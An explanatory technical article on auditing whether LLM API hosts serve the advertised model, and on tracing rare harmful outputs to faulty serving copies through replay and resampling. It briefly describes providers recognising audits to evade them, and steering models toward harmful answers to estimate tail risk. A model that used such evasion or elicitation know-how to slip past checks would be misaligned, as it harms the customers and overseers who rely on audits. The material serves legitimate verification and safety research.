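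Moonshot's tests and the test by Gao and colleagues can find different problems. A host with 8-bit weights might pass all six of Moonshot's tests because its tool calls work, even though its distribution of text is measurably different. A host with the exact weights but a broken template would fail them, which is the right result for a customer. Moonshot's tests are also more useful for repairs, because a malformed tool call gives the host's engineers a specific fault to look for and a large D doesn't.

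### A test based on ranks

Asking an endpoint the same question ten times is unusual, and a dishonest provider might notice it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses each question only once and takes its questions from real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference copy. The reference copy then scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks every possible token from most to least likely and takes the logarithm of the rank of the token that the answer used. The answer's score is the average of these logarithms, so answers made of likely tokens score low.

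If 37 of the 100 reference answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, the endpoint gets a rank of 0.37 on that prompt. An endpoint that runs the same model should get ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. An endpoint that runs a damaged model tends to write tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, which pushes its ranks towards 1. A standard test checks whether the 100 ranks are too uneven to be due to chance.

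Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on providers that replace a share of answers with those of a quantized copy. The table gives each method's power, averaged over shares from 0% to 100%. The tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so an average near 0.05 means a test was no better than guessing.

| Quantized copy | Rank test | Test of matching positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
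| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Neither test can detect the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral with this number of requests, so a provider that quietly moves from 16 to 8 bits would probably pass. A customer may not mind, because many 8-bit copies score about as well as the originals on benchmarks.

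The researchers also ran the same weights on two types of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the A6000. The rank test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the matching test in 8% to 14%, compared with the 5% expected from chance. A change of GPU alone is therefore unlikely to explain a strong result from either test.

Results were stronger on public endpoints, where the rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at Novita. The matching test also flagged both. But for Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, the matching test found a difference in every trial, while the rank test found one in only 19%.

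The cause was that Hugging Face's service left out the space that began each of the reference copy's answers, which shifted every later character by one place. For example, "Canberra" with a leading space and "Canberra" without one match at only one position. When the researchers restored the space, the matching test's rate fell from 100% to 21%. Publishing the first result would have cast doubt on the host because of the missing space.

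### Honest hosts that fail

The missing space was harmless, but many hosts make changes that do affect what a model writes. A common one is adding their own system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tested whether this alone could make a host look dishonest. They tried three system prompts on each of five small models: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared the answers with the same model's answers without a system prompt. The weights never changed, so every flag was a false alarm about the model's identity.

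The matching test flagged 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test flagged 8. Even the single space led the matching test to flag three of the five models.

Most providers report how many tokens a request contained, so an auditor can compare that count with the number the model's official template should produce. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and found that 44% deviated from the official template. Some reported fewer tokens than expected, and some gave counts that varied from call to call. Nine always reported between one and 25 extra tokens, which suggests that the host adds text without telling the customer.

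Wang and colleagues propose looking at the tools a model chooses instead of its wording. In each of 20 situations, they offer the model several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools. The auditor repeats each situation 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools each time, and compares how often the endpoint and the reference pick each one.

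In tests on local models, this method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave one false alarm in the 15 system-prompt cases. It also distinguished nine closed OpenAI models from one another, and detected no difference between those models on OpenAI's own endpoints and on OpenRouter.

Of nine other OpenRouter endpoints, the matching test flagged eight, the rank test seven and the tool-choice test two. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts are right. Five of the nine endpoints had extra tokens, and the tool-choice test accepted four of these, which fits the explanation that hidden prompts had misled the other tests. The tool-choice test could also have missed changes in the weights. It is less sensitive to some of these changes, since it accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B that both other tests flagged.

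Ignoring system prompts is right if the auditor wants to know which model is running, but it is less helpful to a customer whose answers have become worse because of a system prompt.

### Allowing for honest variation

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect partial substitution, in which a provider answers some requests with a cheaper model and charges for the advertised one. Honest hosts can also run the same model in many ways, but a different temperature or default system prompt tends to shift every answer a little, whereas a substitute adds a few answers that are very unusual for the claimed model.

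The auditor measures how unusual an answer is using surprisal, which is −ln(p) for a token with probability p. For a single token, the auditor subtracts the mean surprisal of tokens sampled from the model, then divides by the standard deviation. For a longer answer, the auditor sums these differences before dividing by the square root of the summed variances. The next table applies this to the three-token Australia example, where the logits of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 3, 2 and 0.

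| Answer | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Sydney | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The method counts scores above 3 as atypical. "Melbourne" is atypical if the host uses temperature 1, but not if it uses 1.5. The auditor can't see the host's temperature, so the method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one at which the sum of the whole batch's scores is closest to zero. This removes most of the shift in scores caused by the host's settings. A few answers from another model barely change the fitted temperature, so they still stand out.

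Other settings don't act exactly like a change of temperature, so the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations. These include different temperatures, token limits, repetition penalties and number formats, and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of atypical answers that 95% of honest audits stay within, then uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200.

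The penalties were essential. When Mei and colleagues left them out, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint, which they had earlier found discourages repeated words, in 27% of audits. So even the official service doesn't produce the unmodified distribution of the published weights, and an auditor who treats that distribution as the only honest one can accuse the model's own developer.

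The method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B that appeared to be honest and ordinary. Nobody could inspect the servers, so the endpoints were judged honest based on the hosts' listings and documents and a short check that the temperature setting worked.

The next table shows the statistical power to detect a provider that answers 10% of requests for Qwen3.8-27B with another model. Each audit used 200 requests, so about 20 answers came from the substitute.

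| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The method easily detects a model from another family but has trouble detecting the previous release of the same model. In the last two rows, both substitutes are Qwen3.6-27B. With long answers, the method caught the copy from one provider in 69% of audits and the copy from the developer's platform in none. Doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate for the provider's copy to 93%, but the developer's copy still went undetected. How a host serves a substitute can therefore affect detection as much as which model it is.

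The genuine 90% of answers in these tests came from the researchers' own copy under default settings, so the power might differ against a real mixture from a provider whose settings are unknown. The two older tests had no power against 10% substitution of Qwen3.6-27B when the researchers calibrated them to accept the same range of honest settings. The researchers had to adapt both tests for this comparison, but the matching test still found nothing in a separate check closer to its original design, with ten answers per prompt.

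Ten other endpoints were analysed separately because they served 4-bit models, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. One of these hosts openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. For six Gemma endpoints in this group, the share of long-answer audits flagged ranged from 2% to 53%. These hosts may all be serving the right model, so the 6.9% limit doesn't apply to every honest host.

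When few providers cheat, most of a test's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 5 of 100 endpoints substitute a model, and a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it will flag 4.5 endpoints that substitute a model and 4.75 that don't, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. Repeating the audit removes false alarms due to chance, but not those caused by a host's settings, which will be the same next time.

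### Resellers of closed models

Any method that scores answers with the model itself needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or most of OpenAI's models. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions about obscure numerical facts. A model answers common questions correctly, as its competitors do, and answers very obscure ones differently each time. For some questions in between, it keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models often don't give.

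The auditor collects such questions from the official endpoint, asks them again to measure how often its answers change, and then puts them to the reseller. Fang and colleagues used 224 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the official endpoint's answers changed on 1.3% of them, or about three. Because chance can strongly affect such a small count, they set the limit for an honest reseller at the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, which is between 4% and 5% here. One reseller's answers differed on 5.4% of the questions, but it passed because such a small excess over the limit could easily be chance. Another reseller failed with a rate of 13.4%.

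In controlled tests with 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price range, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It also gave no false alarms in 30 comparisons with varied system prompts, temperatures and added reference text, while the matching test flagged 29 of those comparisons.

They went on to audit 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven.

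| Model | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 0 |

Two of the four Opus results were close to the threshold, but one platform disagreed with the reference on 48% of the questions for Opus and 44% for Sonnet. Four known models disagreed with one another at rates from about 21% to 56%, so a different model would produce results like those two. Another platform's 20% rate for Opus is harder to interpret. It could come from a closely related model, a mixture of models or a wrapper that changes the answers.

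Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the method flagged five of the cheaper versions and one of the more expensive ones. For Sonnet 4.6, it flagged two at the lower price and one at the higher price. Buyers saw the same model name at both prices, and resellers have more reason to cut costs on the cheaper version. Substitution is therefore a plausible explanation, but Fang and colleagues stress that identifying the cause requires independent evidence.

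Some earlier figures on resellers deserve more doubt. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that resembled the much smaller GLM-4-9B. The survey relied mainly on a tool called LLMmap. In tests by Fang and colleagues, LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 models when comparing each with itself, and 19 of 30 when the deployment settings varied. If its error rate in the survey was similar, a large part of the 45.8% could be false alarms. The GPT-5 endpoint's resemblance to GLM-4-9B is a more specific finding and harder to dismiss.

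*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that prompts an endpoint for random numbers or strings, such as a coin toss or a few digits. Models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way, so their answers can help tell them apart. IRIS also estimates what share of an endpoint's answers comes from a known substitute. If 2% of the genuine model's answers look atypical, 42% of the substitute's do, and 14% of the endpoint's do, then the substitute supplies about (14 − 2) / (42 − 2) = 30% of the endpoint's answers.

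Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare pairs of providers offering the same model, and it flagged 14 of 15. They attribute this to real differences in quantization and kernels. If they are right, a sensitive enough test can distinguish nearly any two hosts of a model, and a flag is very weak evidence of dishonesty. Some of the 14 flags may be false alarms, however, since IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 models in tests by Fang and colleagues.

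### Which differences break the promise of a name

Auditors agree that a host must not substitute an entirely different model, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Each test has a definition of "the same model" built into it.

| Audit | Differences it tries to accept | Differences it aims to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | FP16 instead of FP32 | Any other change in the distribution of answers |
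| Zhu and colleagues | None beyond chance | Quantization, hidden prompts, further training, another model |
| Wang and colleagues | System prompts and templates | Another model |
| Mei and colleagues | Temperature, penalties, a default system prompt, some quantization | Another model on some of the requests |
| Fang and colleagues | Prompts, temperature and ordinary variation at the official endpoint | Another model, on all or some requests |
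| Zhang and colleagues | Temperature and reasoning effort | A cheaper model on all or some requests |

Two auditors can correctly test the same host and publish opposite verdicts. Zhang and colleagues leave out decoding settings because a host that charges by the token gains nothing from changing them. This approach is reasonable for finding fraud but poor for protecting customers, because the wrong settings that Moonshot found could spoil answers even though no one profited.

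Mei and colleagues collected the advertised precision of 36 endpoints for two models: 15 listed 8-bit weights, 8 listed 4-bit, 4 listed 16-bit and 9 listed no precision. Providers express their views mainly through such listings. Most of these hosts evidently regard a quantized copy as a legitimate version of the model, and many disclose the quantization. Anthropic's stated aim of equal quality on every platform is a different standard because it concerns the answers, not the number format.

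Gao and colleagues object mainly to changes that a host doesn't disclose, and disclosure seems the best test of whether quantization is acceptable. Customers who choose an endpoint labelled 4-bit can test it and weigh the loss in quality against the price, but customers of the nine unlabelled endpoints can't, and may assume that the host runs the weights as the developer released them. The same reasoning applies to system prompts and penalties, which change answers and which some customers want but others would switch off if they knew about them. It doesn't apply to rounding that varies with the batch, because a host couldn't usefully describe it and it hardly shows in sampled answers.

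Disclosure isn't enough for faults like a wrong template, because the host doesn't know about them. The host isn't being dishonest, but its customers may get worse answers than customers of a competitor that serves well-made 8-bit weights. A test of whether the model works, like Moonshot's, matters more to the host's customers than a test of whether its text has the right distribution.

A provider that is cheating deliberately may try to recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Auditors respond by using questions that look like ordinary traffic, replacing them often and keeping some private. These measures make evasion harder but can't rule it out. A pass is evidence of how the provider handled the auditor's requests, but the provider may have handled other customers' requests differently.

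## Tracing a rare bad output to the copy that produced it

An audit compares many answers, so it can't explain why a model gave one particular answer. Suppose an assistant that normally refuses a dangerous request answers it once, in fluent and usable detail. The copy that answered may have been faulty. If it was healthy, the answer came from an unlucky random draw, something in the conversation that made compliance likely, or both. Before blaming the copy, an investigator needs to know how often healthy copies give such answers.

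### How often one unchanged model stops refusing

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

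| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Across all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The overall rate is a poor guide to the most dangerous requests because stability varied greatly by type of request. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

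At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the changes in that row must come from rounding differences or from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 154 of the 876 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of those. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 50 of the model's 81 changes. Llama gave identical texts for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only one. Most of Llama's 45 or so changes therefore probably reflect real differences in the text, unless the judge is much less consistent on borderline answers.

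A failure that happens once in a thousand answers will usually not appear in a sample of twenty. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
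|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model judged these answers too, and it could have mislabelled some refusals as harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that mislabelled one refusal in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer was a refusal. The result for Olmo-3-7B limits this worry, because it means the judge mislabelled at most about one in 50,000 of that model's refusals on average, though it could have made more mistakes on other models. Even so, the results make it hard to treat one harmful answer as a sign of a broken copy.

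*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If a million requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one of them produces the behaviour is about 63%. A popular service answers far more than a million requests a day, so it will sometimes give terrible answers even when every copy is working correctly.

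Jones and colleagues also observe that a few requests with high elicitation probabilities often account for most of the risk. Suppose 1% of requests each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the other 99% each have a one-in-a-million chance. About 99% of the harmful answers would come from that first 1% of requests. A harmful answer therefore probably came from a conversation that is unusually likely to produce one.

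*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether ordinary serving conditions add to this variation in refusals by comparing answers to the same requests in different batches. It found no overall effect, but the test could only detect changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, so it would miss an increase in harmful answers from 1% to 3%. A few individual answers did change, more often towards unsafe ones, and those changes disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, which fits rounding as the cause.

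*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined a common way to speed up serving, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. With greedy decoding, the main model should accept only the tokens it would have produced itself. The study found no detectable change in safety across about 60,000 samples, and even an adversarially trained draft model changed none of the 4,006 outputs in one test. It leaves open whether this holds at higher temperatures, which most people use.

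### The share of bad outputs from a degraded copy

Suppose a fraction f of requests reaches a degraded copy, which gives some kind of bad output r times as often as a healthy copy. The degraded copy's share of those bad outputs is

f × r / (f × r + 1 − f).

For example, suppose 1% of 100,000 requests reach the degraded copy. If healthy copies give a bad output once in 1,000 requests, they produce 99 bad outputs from their 99,000 requests. If the degraded copy is ten times worse, it produces 10 from its 1,000. The degraded copy then accounts for only 10 of the 109 bad outputs, or about 9%, so any given bad output most likely came from a healthy copy.

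The next table includes 0.8% and 16%, the initial and peak shares of misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025.

| Times as many bad outputs | 0.8% of traffic | 1% of traffic | 16% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 28% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 9.2% | 66% |
| 100 | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 91% | 99.5% |

A degraded copy can produce a bad output that its fault didn't cause. Of the 10 bad outputs in the example, a healthy copy would have produced about one anyway. If a degraded copy produces bad outputs at r times the healthy rate, the fault accounts for (r − 1) / r of them, which is 90% when r is 10 but half when r is 2.

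The answer therefore depends heavily on r, which varies with the type of fault and the type of bad output. For ordinary rounding, r is probably close to 1 for sampled answers, although the experiments can't rule out a change in the rarest ones. In safety tests, the effect of quantization ranged from no measurable change to a severe loss of refusals. Dropping the top token could in principle raise r into the hundreds for some requests. Nobody has published a value of r for harmful answers from a faulty copy in public use.

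### Replaying the recorded answer

An investigator can improve on base rates by checking the copy's output against a reference copy. Token-DiFR, a method that *DiFR* introduced in November 2025, feeds the reference copy the recorded prompt and answer together in a single pass. At each position, the reference copy calculates the logits for the next token from the recorded text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. If the reference copy generated its own answer instead, any differences after the first mismatch would be uninformative. Processing existing text is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.

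The method then repeats the random draw. vLLM samples in the same way as SGLang's deterministic mode, by adding seeded random numbers to the logits, so a reference copy with the same seed gets the same numbers. If the reference picks token a and the record contains token b, the score is

(z(a) + T × g(a)) − (z(b) + T × g(b)),

where z is a token's logit on the reference copy, g is its random number and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. In the Australia example at T = 1, the calculation might look like this.

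| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if this token is in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Sydney | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 3.5 |

If the record contains "Sydney", the answer is wrong, and the copy's logits must have differed somewhat from the reference copy's, as they might after quantization. "Melbourne" would require a much larger difference. With another seed, "Sydney" could have had the highest total on the reference copy too. The score would then be zero, and the wrong answer would be an ordinary result of sampling.

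*DiFR* tested the method on three models at temperature 1, with about a million tokens for each configuration. The next table gives the percentage of tokens that matched the reference's choice.

| Copy under test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, A100 GPUs instead of H200 | 99 | 99 | 97 to 98 |
| Same weights, different serving software | 99 | 99 | 95 |
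| Stored context in FP8 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| 4-bit weights | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Wrong seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

The paper's summary figure, a match on over 98% of tokens for honest copies, holds for the first two models but not always for Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's mixture-of-experts design can magnify rounding differences. In a 300-token answer, an honest copy of Llama would typically have about 3 mismatches and a 4-bit copy about 24. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest copy on different software would have about 15 and a 4-bit copy about 21. An investigator therefore can't interpret a count of mismatches without knowing what is normal for healthy copies of that model. Even a wrong seed leaves most tokens unchanged, because one token is usually far more likely than the others.

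### How much text a verdict needs

Token-DiFR averages the scores of many tokens because a single token rarely carries enough information. *DiFR* measures how well the average works by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered copy scores higher than one from an honest copy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

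| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | Stored context in FP8 | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, about the length of a short answer. But each batch contained tokens drawn at random from many answers. Tokens within one answer share a subject and style, so 300 tokens from a single harmful answer may be less informative.

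AUC also counts a test's performance at false-alarm rates too high to be useful when faults are rare. Counting only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms lowered the figure for 300 tokens to 0.977. Suppose an investigator starts from the 9% probability in the base-rate example and uses a test that catches 90% of degraded copies. If the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy copies, a flagged copy has about a 90% chance of being degraded. If it wrongly flags 5%, the chance is only about 65%.

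An average score can hide a brief fault, such as a flipped bit that changed one token, so the largest score is more informative in that case. Among tokens that the reference would have allowed, only about one in 100,000 from an honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored above roughly 4. In another test, a simulated bug chose at random between the two most likely candidates for 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score couldn't detect this bug reliably, but a version that counted only the very largest scores detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens.

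A mismatch may also not have caused the bad answer. If the reference picks the first word of a refusal where the record has "Sure", the mismatch matters. If the only mismatches are harmless synonyms near the end, the copy may have been quantized, but that probably didn't make it comply. One way to check is to replace the mismatched token with the reference's choice and let the reference copy continue from there with several seeds. If it then refuses nearly every time, the mismatch probably caused the bad answer. This check is not part of the published method, and no operator has reported using it on a harmful answer.

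### What the operator must have recorded

Replay depends on records that the operator kept before anyone complained. Token-DiFR needs the following:

- the exact tokens of the prompt and the answer, including the system prompt, the template and any files or search results;
- the version of the weights and the number format;
- the temperature, top-p, top-k and anything else that affected token selection;
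- the seed and the method that turns it into random numbers.

Replaying an answer produced with speculative decoding requires an extra record for each token. In the method's original form, the main model can accept a draft token, replace it, or add one of its own, and each case uses a different calculation. *DiFR* proposes a way to replay such answers but does not test it.

None of these records identifies the machine. To find out whether other bad answers came from the same place, the operator also needs to log the server, chips, software version and time of each request. OpenAI's Codex investigation relied on records of this kind.

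A replay can also miss a fault that was recorded accurately. Suppose a copy ran at temperature 1.5 instead of 1 and the log correctly records 1.5. A reference copy run at the logged temperature will match the suspect, even though the setting was wrong. The same happens with a faulty template, because its tokens are part of the recorded prompt. The investigator should therefore compare the recorded settings and template with the intended ones before the replay. A reference copy that shares a kernel bug with the suspect will also match it, so the reference copy should run on different kernels if possible, and preferably on a different type of chip.

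*DiFR* also presents Activation-DiFR, which works better on short answers but requires more preparation. While the copy generates an answer, it saves a compressed summary of its intermediate results. The summary is usually a few numbers, made by multiplying thousands of intermediate results by a fixed random matrix. The reference copy later computes the same summary from the recorded text. Small errors appear in the summary even when both copies pick the same token, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Activation-DiFR can't detect bugs in token selection, because they don't change the summary. An operator investigating individual answers would therefore need both methods.

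### What users can check themselves

Users of an open-weight model can replay a host's answers on their own reference copy. At temperature zero they don't need the host's seed, because they only have to check whether the reference copy gives each token the highest logit. *DiFR* tried this on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of a BF16 copy, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an FP8 copy, as advertised. The other three hosts differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. This check can find a persistent fault, but it can't reconstruct an earlier answer sampled at temperature 1 with an unknown seed.

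Users of closed models can do much less because they don't have the weights and usually can't see the full prompt, the seed or which copy answered. Joshi and colleagues report that OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps developers notice changes on the serving side. If the code changed when bad answers began, that would be a useful clue. But the code wouldn't let a developer repeat the calculation, and a chip could be faulty even if the code stayed the same.

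Alternatively, the provider can supply evidence that customers can check with little computation. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider sends a short code with each answer, which commits the provider to the intermediate results of its calculation. The customer then picks some of those results, and the provider has to prove that they match the code. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the customer did not have to run the model. The customer no longer needs a powerful GPU, but in the protocol as described still receives the model, so the method still requires published weights. Older proofs that hide the weights are far slower. *DiFR* cites one system that needs about half an hour for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

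A user of a closed model who gets an alarming answer can save the full conversation, the time and any request number, then send them to the operator. Asking the same question again in a new conversation proves little, since sampling would produce a different answer even from the same copy.

### Signs that point to a faulty copy

When replay is impossible, an investigator has to rely on weaker signs. Incident reports and experiments support some of them, but others rest only on reasonable inference.

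| Sign | What it suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs concentrate on one server type or chip | A copy difference | Documented for misrouted Claude requests and, less strongly, for Codex on older hardware |
| Bad outputs begin on a certain date | A change in the service, but not necessarily in the copies | Documented for faulty servers in 2025 and for a changed prompt in 2026 |
| Garbled text or a sudden change of language | A fault in calculation or token selection | Documented for ChatGPT, Claude and Codex |
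| Fluent harmful text | Chance or the conversation | Documented on healthy copies; for faulty copies in public use, only an inference |
| The same conversation often gives bad answers on a healthy copy | The conversation | Documented in sampling experiments |

Bad outputs clustered on one server are strong evidence of a fault there only if there are enough of them. Suppose an operator has 100 servers with equal traffic and finds 20 bad outputs of the same kind. By chance alone, any given server has about a 1.7% chance of producing two or more, so one or two of the 100 servers will probably do so, and an engineer could mistake this for a pattern. Five bad outputs from one server would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening anywhere in the fleet is only about 1 in 7,000. The engineer should count conversations instead of messages, because sticky routing keeps each conversation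 on the same server, where one bad conversation can produce several bad messages.

The date a fault began is easier to check than the hardware involved, but harder to interpret, because a software release and a new system prompt each affect every copy that receives them. Running exactly the same tokens through copies with and without the release would separate these two causes.

Garbled text is stronger evidence of a faulty copy than a fluent harmful answer is, because healthy copies rarely produce nonsense at ordinary temperatures but do sometimes comply with harmful requests. A fluent answer also contains many tokens that fit together, which random errors alone are unlikely to produce. A brief fault can still start such an answer by changing an early token, so fluent text doesn't rule out a fault. Even then, most of the tokens follow from the model's own probabilities, so an investigator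 should expect to find the same answer on healthy copies, though perhaps much less often.

### Separating chance from the conversation

If the recorded tokens match the reference copy's choices, apart from the few mismatches that are normal for the model, a healthy copy would have given essentially the same answer to the same conversation with the same seed. The copy therefore didn't cause the bad answer, provided the settings were right and the reference doesn't have the same fault. Replay can't show whether the answer was a very rare draw or the model's usual response, because it keeps both the conversation and the random numbers fixed.

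To find out how often a healthy copy gives a harmful answer, the investigator has to rerun the same conversation on it with new seeds. If 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the original answer would not be unusual even for a healthy copy. If none are harmful, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, since a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one harmful answer in 1,000 about 95% of the time.

If a healthy copy often gives harmful answers in this conversation, the investigator still has to find which part of the conversation is responsible. To do this, they change one part at a time, such as the wording of the request, an earlier turn or an attached file, and sample again. Angell and colleagues did something similar with 309 harmful requests. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways that were not meant as jailbreaks. For some requests, the rewording changed the estimated probability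 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The next table compares a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes with the rewrite that produced the most harmful answers on each model.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical change of wording matters less. But a factor of a hundred thousand or more is far larger than any difference experiments have measured between healthy copies with the same weights. Two people who believe they asked the same question may have run very different risks of a bad output, so a comparison of copies has to give each one the same tokens, not just a prompt with the same meaning.

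The results of replay and resampling can be read together.

| Replay of the record | New seeds, same conversation | New seeds, altered conversation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Often bad | Rarely bad | The conversation |
| Matches | Often bad | Often bad | The model's general behaviour |
| Matches | Rarely bad | Rarely bad | Chance |
| Differs where the answer went wrong | Rarely bad | Rarely bad | The copy |

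A conversation can make a harmful answer much more likely while leaving it rare. If the chance rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the answer is a thousand times more likely, but a user would still be unlucky to get it.

Ordinary sampling becomes expensive for very rare answers. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They add steering vectors to the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the steered one. Suppose 100 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely on the original model. The estimated rate is

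(100 / 500) × (1 / 2,000) = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. In their experiments, such estimates agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires the weights, so an operator can use it on a closed model but a customer can't. It also depends on a judge model, whose mistakes matter most when true cases are rare.

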